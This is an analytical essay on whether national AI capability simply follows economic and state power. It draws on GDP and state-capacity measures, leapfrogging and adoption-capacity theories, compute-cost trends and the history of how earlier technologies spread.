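# Do National AI Capabilities Simply Track Existing Economic and State Power?

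## What it would mean for AI capability to follow national power

National AI capability is a country's ability to build artificial intelligence systems, run them at scale and use them in its economy, government and armed forces. Analysts often rank it beside cyber capability, the ability to break into other countries' computer networks and defend one's own. National power, an older and looser idea, is how far a state can get what it wants from other states. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the size of the economy, the income of the population, the competence of the government and sometimes the size of the army.

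Whether AI capability simply tracks power is an empirical question with three possible answers. The first is that capability follows power. Countries with large, rich economies and competent governments would then have the most AI, roughly in proportion to their other resources, and a few economic statistics would be enough to guess a country's place in an AI ranking. The second is that capability is more concentrated than power, so that states rank in the same order but the leaders hold a far larger share of the world's AI than of its output. The third is that AI reorders states, with some small or poor countries ranking well above where their economies would place them and some large ones ranking below.

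Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026), in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, ask whether AI will reinforce the disparities among great powers or let new actors rise. "Reinforce" could mean that AI preserves those disparities or that it widens them. A country with 15 percent of world output could rank first in AI with 15 percent of the world's AI or with half of it, but only in the second case would its share of AI exceed its share of output.

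### What counts as AI capability

Whether AI capability follows national power depends on which of four measures of capability one uses. Inputs are the specialised chips, researchers, engineers and money a country puts into AI. Outputs are the trained models, research papers and patents it produces. Use is the number of its people, firms and agencies that work with AI, regardless of who built it. Military or cyber effect is what its soldiers and intelligence services can do to an opponent with AI that they could not do without it.

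Different measures of AI capability can point in different directions for the same pair of countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The American figure is nearly twelve times the Chinese one, although these are the world's two largest economies. Yet the same paper cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models only about three to eight months behind the strongest American closed models (those whose trained parameters are not released). AI therefore looks far more concentrated than economic power when measured by investment, but China looks like a close second when the models themselves are compared. Part of the discrepancy arises because the investment figure excludes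 any spending by the Chinese state.

Even a single input can be hard to add up. Prabhakar and colleagues treat three kinds of computing capacity separately. A public supercomputer, such as Japan's ABCI 3.0 with its 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, may serve researchers who could not afford such a machine, but its existence is weak evidence of what Japanese companies can train. A company's private cluster may support work on the most advanced models, but owners rarely publish a full inventory. A cloud region, a local group of data centres where customers rent computing, may contain few AI chips or many. The paper also does not combine national estimates of the AI workforce, because the underlying sources define AI jobs differently.

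Counts of outputs such as papers and models can largely miss a country that makes components AI data centres need. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) examines this side of capability, using the World Trade Organization's classification of AI-enabling goods to identify which countries competitively export the equipment, components and materials.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, treats developing AI and deploying it as separate routes to competitiveness. Countries with money, large markets and skilled workers can probably do both. Others may do well by deploying AI built abroad. GAO also separates "drivers", the actions or conditions that enable an outcome, from "signals", which describe progress towards it. A warehouse of chips is a driver, so counting it as capability assumes that somebody will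 use the chips well.

The gap between capability and effect is wider still. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues define AI readiness as the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions a country could draw on. They distinguish it from state capacity, diplomatic influence and international power, since a state can have plenty of one and little of another. They find high readiness in many regions, while a few firms and jurisdictions control advanced chips and the largest cloud services. A reader could therefore conclude from the same article that AI is dispersed or that it is concentrated, depending on whether they meant readiness or control of chips and cloud services.

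### How researchers measure power

The two most popular measures of national power in quantitative research are gross domestic product and an index from the Correlates of War project, according to the Pardee Institute at the University of Denver.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. It can be compared across countries by converting local currencies at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in a poor country than in a rich one. In Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States leads China by $11.2 trillion in 2026 at market rates, but China leads by $11.7 trillion at purchasing power parity. Market rates are better for measuring a country's ability to buy imported chips, which have a world price, while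 purchasing power parity is more accurate for engineers' salaries and construction. Both versions of GDP measure what a country could afford, but as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, GDP does not show how much the government spends on AI.

The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head as a measure of national power. He reasoned that total output overstates the power of poor countries with huge populations, which must spend most of what they produce on feeding, housing and policing their own people and have little left to use abroad. The product equals GDP squared divided by population. The figures below apply this formula to the 2025 shares in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which values GDP at purchasing power parity.

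| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Income per head (world = 1) | Beckley's product (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.6% | 4.3% | 3.4 | 100 |
| China | 19.6% | 17.5% | 1.1 | 44 |
| India | 8.2% | 18.2% | 0.45 | 7 |

China's economy is about a third larger than the American one in the first column but less than half as strong in the last. India has 56 percent of American output but 7 percent of American power by Beckley's measure. An AI ranking with the United States far ahead of China, and China far ahead of India, would therefore seem to fit Beckley's measure fairly well but not economic size. The formula is a rule of thumb, with no obvious reason to count its two factors equally, but it remains in use. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of the Australian think tank's power index, applies it to forecasts for 2035 and gives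 the result a weight of 0.83 percent.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is much older. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's CINC score is the unweighted average of its share of the world total for each component. The score is easy to compute for the nineteenth century but awkward to apply to AI, because three of the components are headcounts and none measures income per head, education or computing. The average is also sensitive to any one component. An earlier version of the data listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15,200 instead of 1,004, and correcting that typing error alone cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

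None of this captures whether a government can get things done. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, which they divide into extracting revenue, coercing (defending borders and keeping order) and administering. They gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the civil service. From these they estimated a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that would explain why the indicators move together. Attempts to estimate two or three separate dimensions failed because the model did not reach a stable solution. States that tax well seem mostly to administer well too. But the numbers of soldiers and police per thousand people had little correlation with the rest (0.26 and 0.03), which is a reason for caution about CINC's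 count of military personnel.

Hanson and Sigman's state capacity scores correlate at 0.91 with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, the usual alternative, and at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head. Capacity and income, measured this way, therefore share about 62% of their variance. A statistical study can in principle tell the two apart, but this overlap makes it harder. The series also ends in 2015 and was last updated in December 2020, according to the *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page of the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg. Studies of AI capability in the 2020s must therefore use old scores or the World Bank's rating.

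### Ranks, gaps and outliers

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, have GDPs in the ratio 4:2:1. The elasticity of AI capability with respect to GDP is the percentage by which capability differs when GDP differs by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, a country with twice the GDP has twice the capability, so the three countries' capabilities are also in the ratio 4:2:1, and A has 57 percent of both the group's GDP and its AI capability. If the elasticity is 2, a country with twice the GDP has four times the capability, so the ratio becomes 16:4:1, and A has 76 percent of the group's AI capability.

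A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. For A, B and C every d is zero, so the rank correlation is 1 at either elasticity, and would still be 1 at an elasticity of 10. A study that reports only a close match between the AI and GDP rankings therefore cannot distinguish "capability follows power" from "capability is more concentrated than power". Distinguishing them requires the elasticity, which researchers estimate by fitting the straight line log(capability) = a + b × log(GDP), where the slope b is the elasticity.

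If country D is added with half of C's GDP and a capability of 3, its predicted capability at an elasticity of 1 is 0.5. Its residual, the gap between actual and predicted capability, is 2.5 units, and its actual capability is six times the prediction. D ranks above both B and C in capability, which lowers the rank correlation between GDP and capability from 1 to 0.4. At an elasticity of 2, D's predicted capability is only 0.25, so D has twelve times the predicted amount but ranks third, behind A and B. A then holds two-thirds of total AI capability, and D still ranks above C. AI capability can therefore become more concentrated at the top while the order of states lower down changes.

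The predictions for D come from a line fitted to the other three countries. A researcher would normally fit the line to all four, which pulls the line towards D. In the case where the elasticity was 1, including D lowers the slope to 0.22, and D falls from six times its predicted value to 1.7 times. Country C now appears to underperform, with half of what the line predicts, although nothing about it has changed. One unusual country would shift the line much less in a sample of 150, but a residual always depends on the other countries in the sample and the variables in the equation. If D is small and very rich, for example, including income per head in the equation might eliminate its residual.

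A rank correlation settles little by itself. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.849 across 143 countries between income group and an "augmentation factor" that adjusts a country's human capital for AI. The factor averages 0.095 in low-income countries and 0.454 in high-income ones. This is strong evidence of a divide between rich and poor countries. But there are only four income groups, so the correlation doesn't show how income relates to the factor among rich countries, where most of the argument about AI leadership takes place.

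### Totals, per-head figures and the direction of cause

Much apparent disagreement comes from comparing totals with per-head figures. Training one of the most advanced models takes the same amount of chips and money whatever the size of the country, so the natural comparison is with total GDP. Adoption is measured as a share of the population, so it is more natural to compare it with income per head. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds that the share of people who use AI rises with GDP per head, more gradually among richer countries.

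Per-head figures and totals can rank the same countries in opposite order. If 40 percent of Americans and 10 percent of Indians used AI, the United States would have four times India's rate of use, but India would have slightly more users. Per-head rankings tend to favour small rich states, while rankings by total favour large ones. A small state's high place in a per-head AI ranking is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed the order of countries, because the state may already have ranked as high in income per head.

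Even when a study compares like with like, a strong correlation between AI capability and wealth can have several explanations. Rich countries may have more AI because they can pay for it. Heavier use of AI may already be making some countries richer. Or good universities and competent governments may have produced both the wealth and the AI. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact if the AI score includes measures, such as broadband access or government quality, that rise with income anyway.

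Timing helps a little in separating the effects of state capacity from those of income. Hanson and Sigman compared state capacity in 1960 with income in 2010, holding constant 1960 income, level of democracy and tax revenue. Countries with one unit more capacity in 1960, about one standard deviation, were richer fifty years later. Hanson and Sigman put the difference at 59 percent, but converting their coefficient exactly from logarithms gives about 80 percent. A country's income today therefore partly reflects its state capacity two generations ago, and a correlation between income and AI may partly reflect that earlier capacity too.

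Nobody has fifty years of data on AI, but Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues followed countries from 2019 to 2023 to see whether rises in AI readiness, or the adoption of a first national AI strategy, came before improvements in digital government and similar indicators. The effects were small and statistically uncertain, and the researchers treat them as associations. A study this short could easily miss a real effect, so the results provide little evidence for or against one.

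## Why new technology might entrench strong states or let weaker ones overtake

Predictions about how AI will affect the ranking of states rely heavily on theories that economists and political scientists developed for earlier technologies, because there are only a few years of data on AI. Some of these theories explain how a lagging country can overtake a leader, and others explain why leaders tend to stay ahead. They conflict less than they seem to, because each applies only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of those conditions better than others.

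### How a laggard might overtake

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that starting late can be an advantage. A country that industrialises late can import machines and methods that others spent decades perfecting, so it may grow faster than the leaders did. The further behind it is, the more it has to import. But it lacks the capital and experienced entrepreneurs that the leaders had, so some other institution must supply them. In Gerschenkron's account, this was large banks in Germany and the state in Russia. He found that the more backward the country was, the more coercive these institutions were and the more they held down consumption.

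Applied to AI, the argument implies fast catch-up in countries whose governments or banks can direct money into chips and training, and little catch-up elsewhere. Catching up therefore still requires state capacity. The argument also does not explain why a country borrowing technology would overtake the country it borrows from.

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) offer a mechanism for that last step in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. Their model has two countries with equal workforces, which make food and manufactured goods. Workers in both countries are equally productive at growing food, but their productivity in manufacturing depends on how much their country has already produced with a given technology. The model assumes that this experience does not cross borders, because people pass it on mostly in person. Consumers spend a share μ of their income, more than half, on manufactured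 goods.

At first the leader makes all the manufactured goods and the laggard grows all the food. The leader's workers therefore receive μ, the share of world spending that goes to manufactured goods, and the laggard's equally numerous workers receive the remaining 1 − μ. The leader's wage is then μ/(1 − μ) times the laggard's, or 1.5 times if μ is 0.6. The leader's advantage in manufacturing grows as it gains experience.

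Then a new technology arrives. It is better than the old one for a country with equal experience of both, but nobody has any experience of it yet. Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 10 units a day with the old technology and would make 8 with the new one. No firm there has a reason to switch. In the lagging country, where a worker makes only 5 units with the old technology, the new one is attractive. With a wage of 1, a unit costs 1/8, or 0.125, which undercuts the leader's cost of 1.5/10, or 0.15. The laggard adopts and the leader does not whenever

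(1 − μ)/μ < A₂/A₁ < 1,

where A₂ is the initial productivity of the new technology and A₁ is the leader's productivity with the old one. At μ = 0.6, the new technology must start out between 67 and 100 percent as productive as the leader's old one.

Competition immediately cuts the leader's wage advantage from 1.5 to 1.25. The laggard then learns quickly because its technology is new, while the leader has little left to learn about its own. Eventually the laggard's productivity passes the leader's and the pattern of trade reverses. The former leader, now with lower wages, may be the first to adopt the next technology.

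The process fails if any of four conditions is missing:

- **A large wage gap.** Without one, the laggard can't offset the new technology's poor initial productivity.
- **A disappointing start.** If the new technology is better from the first day even for experienced producers, the leader adopts it too.
- **Little transfer of experience.** If skill with the old technology helps with the new one, the leader starts ahead in both.
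- **Large eventual gains.** The new technology must come to outperform the old one by a wide margin.

Brezis and colleagues also assume that everything a firm learns spills over to the rest of its country's industry. A firm that could keep the benefits of its own learning might accept early losses from switching to a new technology, and a government could subsidise the switch. Leapfrogging is hard to recognise while it is happening. They suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japanese output per head never passed the American level at purchasing power parity.

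The model predicts that countries with high wages and successful older software industries will hesitate to adopt AI, while poorer countries will adopt it first and learn faster.

Small states might also gain on large ones if a new technology makes attacks cheap. Nye (2010) argues in *Cyber Power* that entering cyberspace costs little, that attackers can hide there, and that large states have much to lose because their armies and economies depend on complex networks. A criminal can rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that floods a target with traffic, for a few hundred dollars. Aircraft carrier fleets, by contrast, cost so much that the United States can still dominate the sea. Nye concludes that gaps in power are narrower in cyberspace and that no state can dominate it in the same way.

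Nye stresses that gaps in power remain even where they have narrowed. An attack on a well-defended target such as military communications may require a large intelligence agency to break codes or get physical access. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Cyberpower and International Security* (2012) likewise distinguishes simple cyber weapons, which are cheap and easy to find, from those able to do serious damage, which are not. Poor states such as North Korea have nevertheless run damaging operations. If the same is true of AI, small states will gain more in their ability to do harm than in their ability to build advanced models. A country could then matter more in a conflict without rising in any ranking of chips or researchers.

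### Why leaders might stay ahead

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, in which the adoption of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change the way it recruits, trains and fights. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on matching the American fleet and turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles. Suicide bombing was cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did.

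Adoption-capacity theory therefore predicts that new technology will entrench strong states mainly when money is the obstacle to adopting it. When adoption requires organisational change, an established power may do worse than a newcomer with fewer routines to abandon. Even an expensive innovation can help a newcomer if it makes the leader's existing equipment obsolete. Horowitz argues that the dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship of 1906, helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace. Costs can also fall, as they did when nuclear knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, which allowed poorer states to start weapons programmes.

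Training an advanced AI model seems to depend mainly on money, so the theory predicts that large, rich economies will lead until the cost drops. Reorganising an army or a tax office around AI depends less on money, so the ranking of states could change there. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument that a country gains most from a technology like electricity by spreading it widely through its economy, regardless of who invented it.

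But organisational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argued in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. Without an agreed measure, analysts may call a state inflexible only after it has failed to adopt an innovation, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

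Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the complexity of modern weapons helps entrench strong states. Imitating a weapon is cheaper than inventing it only if the imitator's industry can already make such things and the inventor's know-how leaks out. Both conditions often held in the early twentieth century, but in their view neither holds for the most advanced weapons today. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A country needs specialised laboratories, factories and workers, which they call absorptive capacity, before it can use a foreign design. Much of the other knowledge it needs is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through experience and can't fully write it down.

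Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines from 2010 to 2015. Yet three of the four J-20s that performed at China's main air show in November 2018 had Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli estimate that imitation saved 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, although the prices they quote ($100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, its American counterpart) imply 16 to 30 percent. Even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it.

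China struggled despite having so much help, which is strong evidence that imitation isn't easy but weaker evidence about military power as a whole. An article in China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, points out that China can still save money by imitating and can produce equipment faster and in larger quantities than the United States, although being behind doesn't guarantee that it will catch up. A large number of slightly inferior aircraft might be enough. Gilli and Gilli expect that states will need massive investment and much trial and error to build AI into weapons, and that imitation will become even harder as weapons become more autonomous.

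Very large fixed costs could also entrench strong states. If a competitive model costs $10 billion to develop, that is 0.03 percent of a $30 trillion economy but 2 percent of a $500 billion one. The developer can then spread the cost over all its users, which favours whoever has the largest market, and the income helps pay for more chips and the next model. If each of these steps holds, AI capability should become more concentrated than GDP, and small economies may stop competing altogether.

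In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) draw a causal diagram of a similar loop, in which growing use of AI creates chip shortages, the shortages prompt investment, and the new capacity allows more growth. They expect growth to level off when electricity, water or skilled workers run short, unless a country can obtain these abroad. A leader with plenty of chips but too few power stations could therefore lose ground. The diagram has no estimated numbers and leaves out improvements in training efficiency, so it can't show how far such improvements would help followers.

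### Which conditions AI meets

AI probably offers the large eventual gains that leapfrogging requires, but it meets the other conditions poorly, at least for building advanced models. American private investment in AI is large, so the leading country has not ignored the new technology. Low wages are only a modest advantage because chips sell at a world price. Experience with cloud computing and large software systems carries over to AI. A few big companies also do much of the learning themselves, so they have reason to accept early losses.

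The leapfrogging model fits the use of AI better than its development. A bank with reliable old software and well-paid staff who know it may gain less from adopting AI than a new bank in a poorer country. The model would apply more to AI development if a new method made today's chips and expertise much less useful.

AI models cost little to copy, which weakens the comparison with fighter aircraft. Stolen designs did not give China an F-22 because it still had to manufacture one, whereas a copy of a trained AI model is the finished product. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a state with modest skills can then run or adapt it. But to build the next model, a state also needs engineering experience and the lessons of failed experiments, which the download does not include, and it needs chips to serve many users. Nye describes cyberspace as having a physical layer, where resources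 are scarce, and an informational layer, where costs are low. AI models can spread through the informational layer as long as developers keep releasing them, while control of the chips stays concentrated.

Trends in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, could help either strong states or weaker ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimated how much of each score came from training compute, technical progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own methods. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. But among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent,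 after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

A state must keep buying chips to have the best model, but it can wait if it only wants a fixed level of performance. Skill also matters, since some developers got up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as others. But Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from model size and the amount of training text, so they probably miss much of the later trial-and-error training, which has since become more important.

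*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from three to sixty each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the factor at about six. It compares models that share a training recipe to estimate how capability rises with compute, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. The highest figure comes from the post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. One reader objects that the estimate depends on a few models whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

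The faster the compute needed for a given capability falls, the sooner a follower can catch up to today's best model. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns of every improvement immediately. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the country can match that model after log 10/log g years, which is about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if it is 6 and 7 months if it is 60. The Chinese lag of three to eight months fits either a very fast fall in the compute needed or a compute gap well below tenfold.

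Better algorithms may also help rich countries more. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), algorithmic progress has so far mostly favoured training at large scale, so a country that learns the leader's methods but lacks its chips may gain little. By contrast, in the model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets catch up in the long run even if progress favours large scale, provided that some improvements continue to spread. The paper notes that secrecy could slow them substantially. If catching up takes many years, it would do little to help a state already in a crisis.

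Diffusion alone does not put a follower ahead, either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction δ of its gap with the leader each month by copying. If the leader advances by a constant v points a month and the follower's own research adds a constant u, the gap settles at (v − u)/δ. With v = 2, u = 1 and δ = 0.1, the gap settles at 10 points, and if the leader speeds up to 4 points a month, it grows to 30. Copying keeps the gap from growing indefinitely, but the follower overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

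More recent evidence makes the size of a single training run look less decisive than it did in the data up to March 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

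These claims are compatible if finding better algorithms takes many chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With equal labour, a country with ten times the research compute would then progress 2.8 times as fast. Developing the algorithms can therefore take a lot of compute even when the final training run is small, and a talented but poor country would still be at a disadvantage.

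Using AI is becoming cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements alone cut the price of a given level of performance about threefold a year. Whether this changes the ranking of states depends on how useful older technology remains. A crude nuclear weapon is still dangerous when rivals have better ones, which is why falling costs mattered so much in Horowitz's account. Last year's AI model may still help a tax office process returns as well as it ever did, but it may be nearly useless for breaking into a network whose defenders have used a newer model to find and fix the weak points. Cheaper AI should therefore help poorer states more in administration and everyday business than in direct contests with a leading state.

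The theories imply different patterns in the data:

| Observation | Capability follows power | Capability is more concentrated than power | AI reorders states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of AI capability with respect to GDP | About 1 | Well above 1 | No particular value; many countries far from the fitted line |
| Rank correlation between AI capability and GDP | High and stable | High and stable | Low or falling |
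| Followers' lag behind the best models | Stable | Grows as training and research costs rise | Shrinks until some followers lead |
| Main winners from a new method | Large economies, roughly in proportion to size | States with the most chips | States with lower wages or less investment in older methods |
| States able to carry out advanced cyberattacks | Mostly large, rich states | A few leaders | Many small or poor states as well |

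## What earlier technologies did to the ranking of states

Steam power, electricity and computers have had decades to spread, so researchers can check whether they moved countries up or down the ranking. Statistics on most countries show the average pattern, and the histories of individual countries help explain the exceptions.

### Technology in 1500 and income today

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) covers the longest period and examines whether places with advanced technology in the distant past are still ahead. It records which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 within the borders of more than a hundred modern countries. For the two early dates, it checks for basic technologies such as writing, wheeled vehicles and iron weapons. For 1500, it checks for about two dozen, including paper, the magnetic compass and field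 artillery. Each country's score, from 0 to 1, is an average across five sectors: agriculture, transport, communications, industry and the military. Where several cultures lived inside the same borders, the score is based on the most advanced one.

Countries that scored well at one date tended to score well at the next. The correlation is 0.62 between 1000 BC and AD 0, and 0.69 between each of those dates and 1500. To connect the scores with the present, Comin and colleagues fitted the line

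log(income per head in 2002) = α + β × (technology score).

For the 1500 scores, β is 1.57, so a country with every technology on the list in 1500 would be about five times as rich today as a country with none. But the 1500 scores explain only 18 percent of the variation in income, and the two earlier sets of scores explain almost none of it.

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fit the pattern worst. They had some of the lowest scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries. European settlers brought their technology with them, so Comin and colleagues adjusted each country's score to reflect where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500, using a weighted average of those places' scores. If 80 percent of a population has ancestors from places that scored 0.9 and the rest from places that scored 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.78. With this correction, β rises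 to 3.26, which implies a 26-fold difference in income between the top and bottom of the scale, and the score explains half of the variation in income. When the original and adjusted scores are both in the same equation, only the adjusted score reliably predicts income.

On the adjusted scale, Western Europe scores 0.92 and sub-Saharan Africa 0.30. Multiplying the gap by β gives a predicted income ratio of 7.6, against an actual ratio of 13.3. All this seems to favour the view that old advantages last. Among the most advanced civilisations, however, the order changed a great deal:

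| | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Indian civilisation | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Arab world | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last column measures how intensively each country uses ten modern technologies, relative to the United States. This scale differs from that of the other columns, so only the order is comparable across columns. Some of the early scores are also assumptions, because the archaeological atlas behind them treats every area with written history as fully advanced. Still, Western Europe went from last of the four to first. Long-run persistence mostly separates these old civilisations from everybody else, so it is little help in understanding a contest between two of them, such as the one between the United States and China.

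Even the average pattern may be weaker than it looks. Neighbouring countries resembled each other in 1500 and still do, for many reasons besides technology, so a hundred countries provide much less information than a hundred independent cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) suspect that many such studies report unusually strong results because they do not handle this problem properly. When Comin and colleagues controlled for continent, β fell by about a third. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides, re-examines 25 well-known findings with controls for world region and geographic trends, and Comin and colleagues' result appears to shrink the most.

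Something else, such as good institutions, could have produced both the old technology and the modern income. To test this, Comin and colleagues subtracted each country's overall level of technology and looked at single sectors. Early leads within sectors still persisted, which institutions affecting the whole country can't easily explain. One plausible reason is that old technology makes new technology easier to adopt, as skill in metalworking did for the printing press. Comin and colleagues think their results explain today's differences better than they predict future ones, because nearly every technology now reaches nearly every country.

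### Arriving sooner, used less

If technologies now arrive everywhere, countries differ mainly in how much they use them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017) studies 25 technologies in 139 countries, invented between 1779 (the mule spindle, for spinning cotton) and 1983 (the internet). It separates how many years a technology took to reach a country (the adoption lag) from how much the country used it, after allowing for income and late arrival (the intensity of use). On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

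Non-Western countries came closer to Western ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. According to Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 arrived about 3 years later. Meanwhile, the intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from 55 percent of the Western level to about 24 percent. The 24 percent figure is a rough average, because individual technologies vary widely around the trend for intensity.

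Comin and Mestieri fed these trends into a model of economic growth and could account for about three-quarters of the widening income gap between the two groups. Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western ones in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the nineteenth century the gap grew mostly because technologies reached poorer countries late, and in the twentieth mostly because those countries used them less. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged. Their "Western" group includes Japan, which was poor in 1820 and is probably there only because it later became rich. Choosing countries this way exaggerates divergence, though one country out of seventeen can't account for much of it.

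This history implies that when people in a country first use a chatbot will be a poor predictor of the country's eventual position. It also suggests that a technology can reach every country within a few years and still leave the richest ones further ahead.

### Leading industries and general-purpose technologies

Comin and Mestieri compare rich countries with poor ones. Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to the great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that spreading a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries over decades, matters more to a state's rise than dominating the newest fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles, chemicals or consumer electronics. Many scholars believe that states rise by dominating such industries and collecting the profits, which Ding calls the leading-sector view. He thinks that spreading a general-purpose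 technology takes many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors, and he calls the schools and training that produce those engineers "skill infrastructure".

He tests the idea on three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarise and criticise:

- **First industrial revolution.** The leading-sector view credits Britain's success to textiles and steam engines. Ding credits the spread of machinery across many industries, which depended on a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Mechanics' institutes, which taught working people in night lectures, helped to train them.
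- **Second industrial revolution.** Germany had the best chemical industry and outstanding scientists, but the United States became the leading economy. American factories spread machine tools and interchangeable parts, and applied basic chemical processes across many industries.
- **Third industrial revolution.** Japan dominated several branches of electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But computers spread faster and further in the United States, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

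The United States passed Britain as the leading economy during the second industrial revolution and kept its lead in the third. All the countries Ding studies were already among the six most powerful by a measure that combines economic size and efficiency. His theory is therefore about the order of states at the top, and it gives little reason to expect a small or poor state to join them.

The most damaging objection is that the theory may work only in hindsight. Drezner points out that it is of limited use for the future if nobody can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Wei and Solingen ask which features make a training system effective, since judging the system by whether the technology later spread would make the argument circular. Ding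 concedes that he doesn't specify them. The institutions have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, and only their purpose stayed the same. His book also statistically compares software engineering skills and the spread of computers in a wider range of countries, so the theory doesn't rest entirely on three episodes.

Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of the American one, although it was closer to half. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japanese GDP per head reached about 85 percent of the American level, and total GDP 71 percent. These percentages can't both use the same exchange rate, because half the population at 85 percent of the income gives a total of about 43 percent. The 71 percent figure presumably uses market rates, when the yen was very strong. If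 the total is 43 percent, Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, puts Japan at a little over a third of American power. Kang's objection has some force, because Japan would have needed twice the American income per head to match American output, however well it had spread computers. The United States also had more people and land than Germany during the second industrial revolution, which may explain part of what Ding attributes to machine tools.

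Wei and Solingen also doubt that one can study diffusion country by country. A state may depend on foreign suppliers, and the leading state can share or withhold its technology. This matters more for advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, than it did for machine tools.

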